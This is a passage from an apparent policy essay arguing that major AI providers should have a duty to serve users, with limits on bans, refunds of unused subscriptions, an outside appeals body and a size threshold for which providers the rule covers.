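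The rule would have let OpenAI ban the Date Bait scammers at once, since a warning would have given them time to move their victims elsewhere. It could have blocked log4j's suspicious requests but would have had to ask about them before closing the account. Anthropic could enforce its rule against cruelty by closing chats and temporarily suspending anyone who kept coming back to torment the model.

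Under a duty to serve, providers would have to drop some standard contract terms, including Anthropic's right to suspend users outside Europe without notice and its rule against conduct that could harm its reputation. Embarrassment would not be a good enough reason to deny service, because an unpopular customer can embarrass a company without doing anything wrong. Providers would also have to refund unused subscriptions, as Starkey did for the doctor who swore at him.

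An outside body would have to hear the disputes that the provider's own reviewers didn't settle. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. If 1% of those users had gone on to an outside body and each case had taken two hours, the work would have occupied about nine people for six months. That is manageable for one provider, though more than 1% would probably complain if the body were neutral and free to use. The body could start with complaints from permanently banned users and business customers, who have the most to lose, and not hear complaints about closed chats.

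The rule should cover only providers whose general-purpose models many people and businesses rely on, because the argument from power applies to them. Auren, the personal growth app that lets its model block users, is one small product among many, and a person it rejects can get most of what it offers elsewhere. A legislature could set a threshold by number of users, as the Digital Services Act does for its strictest duties, and lower it if people come to need AI as they did the telephone.
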